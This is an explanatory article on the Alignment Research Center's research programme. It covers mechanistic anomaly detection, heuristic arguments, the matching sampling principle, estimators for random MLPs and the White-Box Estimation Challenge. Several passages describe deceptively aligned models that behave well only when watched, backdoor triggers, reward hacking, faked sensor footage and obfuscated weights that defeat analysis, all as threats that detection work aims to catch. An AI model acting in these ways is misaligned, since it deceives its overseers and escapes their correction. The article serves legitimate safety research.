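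Researchers can also easily overestimate how much of a model's knowledge is missing from its output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in about 96% of pairs. But most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was already in the model's output scores, which measure how strongly it favours yes over no and ranked 89% of pairs correctly. Changing the score at which the answer switches from no to yes raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

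In all these tests, the experimenters knew the right answers and could state them in ordinary words, so none of the tests involved ontology mismatch. A reporter that simulated a researcher with good tools for studying the model could have scored as well as a direct translator. The worst-case problem arises when even that researcher, with all the AI help the budget allows, would get the answer wrong.

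### Explaining the normal case

In November 2022 Christiano described a way to catch the thief without translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes explaining why the predictor behaves as it does in cases people trust, then flagging any new case that the explanation doesn't cover.

In the vault example, the owners collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. They look for an explanation of why the predictor keeps predicting images of a diamond, based on its weights and the kind of inputs it receives. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms and reaches the camera. When the predictor also predicts an image of a diamond for a new plan, the owners check whether the same explanation accounts for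 that prediction.

If a thief puts up a screen, the camera no longer receives light from the diamond's atoms. If he swaps in a fake between two frames, the arrangement of atoms has not been stable. Even a perfect atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly. The diamond normally stays intact because small disturbances can't dislodge its atoms, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind.

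More generally, let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, such as how clearly the predicted video shows a diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the method estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among trusted cases. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing, so it could flag an ordinary-looking input and pass a strange one. Christiano hoped it would also catch an AI that behaves well in training only so that it survives until it can rebel, because its good behaviour and its later betrayal would have different internal causes.

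An unusual cause can be harmless. If the vault moved the diamond to safety during a fire and then put it back, the normal explanation would fail even though nobody had stolen anything. People would have to investigate such alarms, and a planner that keeps finding new ways to protect the diamond might set off many of them.

The larger difficulty was that nobody had an adequate definition of an explanation. ARC hoped to supply one with heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation without proving the estimate correct. ARC would then need a way to tell how much of a new output an explanation covers, and a way to find explanations. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible.

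He suggested easier problems for experiments, such as detecting backdoors, where someone has trained a model to behave normally except when its input contains a hidden trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models that had learned to behave oddly under certain conditions. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not on others. They flagged cases whose features differed from those seen in training, without first explaining the normal behaviour, so the experiments tested only a loose version of ARC's idea.

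ARC has made little progress on the full version. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer gave his personal view that mechanistic anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment (a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims) and reward hacking (a model scores well by means nobody intended). But he wrote that nobody had turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Winer couldn't begin to say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan, mostly set aside while the team works on why models get a low loss at all.

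## Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

To explain why a model gets a low loss, ARC has to reason about a computation far too large for anyone to prove much about, so it uses methods weaker than proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general way to estimate a quantity by reasoning about the computation that produces it.

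### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument usually treats two things as independent until someone gives a reason not to, and anyone can revise it by pointing out more structure. For example, a quarter of the numbers from 1 to 1,200 are divisible by 4, and a sixth are divisible by 6. If the two were independent, 1 in 24 would be divisible by both, or 50 numbers. But multiples of 4 are even, so they only need a factor of 3 to be multiples of 6. This raises the estimate to a third of a quarter, or 100 numbers, which is the correct count.

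Such estimates can be useful long before there is a proof. In his June 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Michael Winer estimated that half the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, treating each number as a coin flip. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the even and odd counts stay about as close as they would if coin flips decided them. The hypothesis was still unproven when Winer wrote, but a proof found with AI followed in November.

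ARC also relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that when a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason someone could point out. Winer's example is a random circuit of reversible logic gates, which shuffles the 2^N possible states of N bits. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, the probability that it leaves every state unchanged is 1/(2^N)!, or 1 in 40,320 for three bits. If a circuit on a hundred bits left every state unchanged, ARC would expect to find a structural reason.

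### Matching random sampling

ARC had no standard for judging whether its estimates were good enough until it turned to rare failures. Suppose developers build a catastrophe detector, a second system that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and train the model to set it off less often. They need to know how often the model sets it off, but they can't find out by running the model on random inputs when catastrophes are too rare to turn up.

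The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimate deduced from a network's weights can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time, given a suitable explanation of the network.

In symbols, M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a random context. The estimator G receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation π, whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every type of network there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights an explanation π, such that for every ε:

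- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²);
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)];
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions match the running time and accuracy of sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes 1/ε² times as long as one run and gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs and has to be at least as accurate as their average.

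The contexts prevent a trivial solution in which the explanation states the network's average output and the estimator copies it. The explanation has to work for a random context, and it generally has no room to list an answer for each one.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main rule is that an estimator must never assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, an initial heuristic argument estimates its average output as 0, and it then outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation has to answer 100/2^100, which is practically zero, because it can't draw conclusions about the other inputs from the ones checked. That answer seems absurd if the network always outputs 1, but ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation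 for this behaviour. The rule is meant for models that behave well whenever someone is testing them. An estimator may still choose at random which cases to check.

ARC argues that an estimator could follow this rule and still keep up with sampling, because any gap between its estimate and the true value that is too large to be chance must have a structural cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only the first 10 bits affect the output, the explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can then get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

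In general, ARC aims only to match sampling, but it expects to do much better on networks with a lot of structure. In its simplest example, a detector goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^-18, so finding one case by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating each probability separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million runs.

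This saving requires the three conditions to be independent. If a hidden trigger made them occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. If the explanation missed the trigger, developers would be wrongly reassured in the very case they were worried about.

Even if the principle is true and an explanation exists, there may be no way to find it. The more useful version of the principle adds a second algorithm that tracks training and builds the explanation in about the same time. This would roughly double the computation required, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

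### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to every result, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues set the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated the network's average output on Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs without running any inputs through it.

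They described the activity of each layer by its cumulants, numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

The calculation starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Multiplying by the weights mixes the neurons, and a formula gives the new cumulants from the old ones. The next step, replacing negative values with zero, is harder. For a single neuron with a standard Gaussian input, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For many correlated neurons, Wu and colleagues approximated the function by a series of polynomials and dropped the smaller terms. They repeated both steps for each layer to estimate the mean output. Tracking cumulants up to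 order K makes the squared error shrink as 1/n^K as the width n grows, but higher orders take more computation.

They proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error target, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments with the usual activation function, they tested widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and checked the estimates against about 17 billion samples. At width 256 and with the same amount of computation, their best methods had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order method did worse than sampling.

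These comparisons count arithmetic operations. On a real computer, the methods often take longer than sampling because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

The results on rare events are closer to what ARC needs for safety. Wu and colleagues made the last layer register only values above 3, then estimated how often they occurred. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their method had a relative error below 30% even for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Sampling with that much computation would almost always produce no such events.

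All of this applies to untrained networks. In a wide random network, different neurons are only weakly correlated, so the neglected terms are small. Training can make particular high-order terms large, and the method might then neglect the terms that produce a dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimator's explanation after every step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

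Wu and colleagues trained one very small network to imitate a larger random one, using gradient descent on their estimates. This method worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. It ran the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants received the weights of random MLPs and had to estimate the average activity of the final layer within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling, and unlimited help from language models.

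The networks in the first prize round were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), describes a new cumulant method whose error on 30 test networks was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order version. Its error was still about eight times that of a method using carefully spaced sample inputs.

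For the second round, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. That seems to have helped. 504aldo, a one-person team, reported in *Everything we tried* that it held about tenth place with a third-order cumulant method. The round offered $100,000 in prizes, on top of the first round's $50,000. Entries closed on 17 October, and winners were due on 15 November.

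The contest suggests that depth is a serious obstacle, even with random weights. But it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns the best possible mechanistic estimator rather than the ones people have found so far.

ARC had also hoped for a stronger principle, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. The squared error of sampling falls like 1/m after m samples, which is too slow for the errors to add up to a finite total. The stronger conjecture required the mechanistic estimator's errors to have a finite total. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is possible for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample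 and the disproof during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI.

The original principle still holds, since it only requires performing as well as sampling. The collaboration used an OpenAI model to help with ARC's mathematics, which is different from OpenAI using ARC's methods on its own models. Those methods are still a long way from working on a trained frontier model.

### From watching training to preventing catastrophe

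In the finished system Winer described, a monitor would detect structure as it appears in the model's weights during training and turn it into advice for an estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the inputs the model is likely to receive to estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to make that estimate acceptably small, even if they had never seen the model fail.

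The part that finds structure and turns it into advice is mostly missing. Winer wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". By 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights.

Its best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compression. AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why this is difficult. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to specify the trained network, but recovering the network from them means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggested that the advice might include a series of longer programs that each take less time to run.

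Another gap concerns real data, because no analysis of a network's weights can reveal how often people will ask it for help with homework. Winer was willing to learn such facts from samples, since natural data hasn't been optimized to fool anyone, whereas training may have optimized a model to do so. ARC had spent very little time working out the details.

ARC had also spent little time on what to train the model towards. The estimator needs a mathematical definition of a good or catastrophic output, which a detector can't provide if a capable model can fool it. Winer considered this the most neglected part of the agenda.

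### Objections to the plan

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* refers readers to a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. By the time he left, he thought the ambitious plan was much less likely to work than the 10–20% chance he said his colleagues usually gave it. He doubted that anyone could create a formal language for all heuristic arguments, but he worried more about facts that have no explanation inside a network.

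A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training text. The weights don't explain why the world contained a president of that name, so an explanation of the model's behaviour has to take some facts as given. But it might then also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, which is what ARC needs to explain.

In 2026, ARC said it wanted to explain everything in a purely computational system, a bolder aim than it had when Matolcsi was there. For example, if two programs play chess, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. The method can leave only facts about outside data unexplained, and it should prefer simple facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes very few parameters to describe, while "this model always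 behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

The distinction is reasonable, but ARC hasn't yet shown that an algorithm can draw it in practice. ARC also acknowledged that explaining everything else makes the plan look much more ambitious.

Matolcsi next objected that the search for explanations could waste effort. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people. ARC replied that it no longer needs to choose what to explain. It wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network learned, and the estimator can work out unstructured details when a question requires them.

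He also objected to explanations that rely on goals. It's reasonable to expect food in a shop because competent staff want to keep the shelves full, but "the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to" is equally true whether the AI is guarding the diamond or faking the footage. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to do the job. On this last case, ARC replied that it can't promise that an aligned AI will align its successors, but it can give automated researchers the same techniques that it gives people.

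Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. Winer wrote that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case.

ARC proposes watching all of training and recording each structure before anything can hide it. This makes sense for a developer training its own model, but an outside auditor given only the finished weights would have little to work with.

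### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduced the case for the plan to two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thought this very likely, because people surprised by the result of a computational experiment have almost always come to understand it eventually. If so, neural networks would be much more complex than other computations, but not different in kind.

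The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviours, so perhaps it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. Christiano put the odds of this at less than 50-50. The history of mathematics seems weaker evidence for this bet than for the first, because mathematicians can choose problems they have some hope of understanding, while ARC has to explain whatever training produces.

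Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its ambitious goals. To do so, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

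That is a small reduction for a plan meant to address the core of alignment, but Christiano thought very few other projects offered as much. He also saw a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup. If the plan was going to fail, he thought there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.
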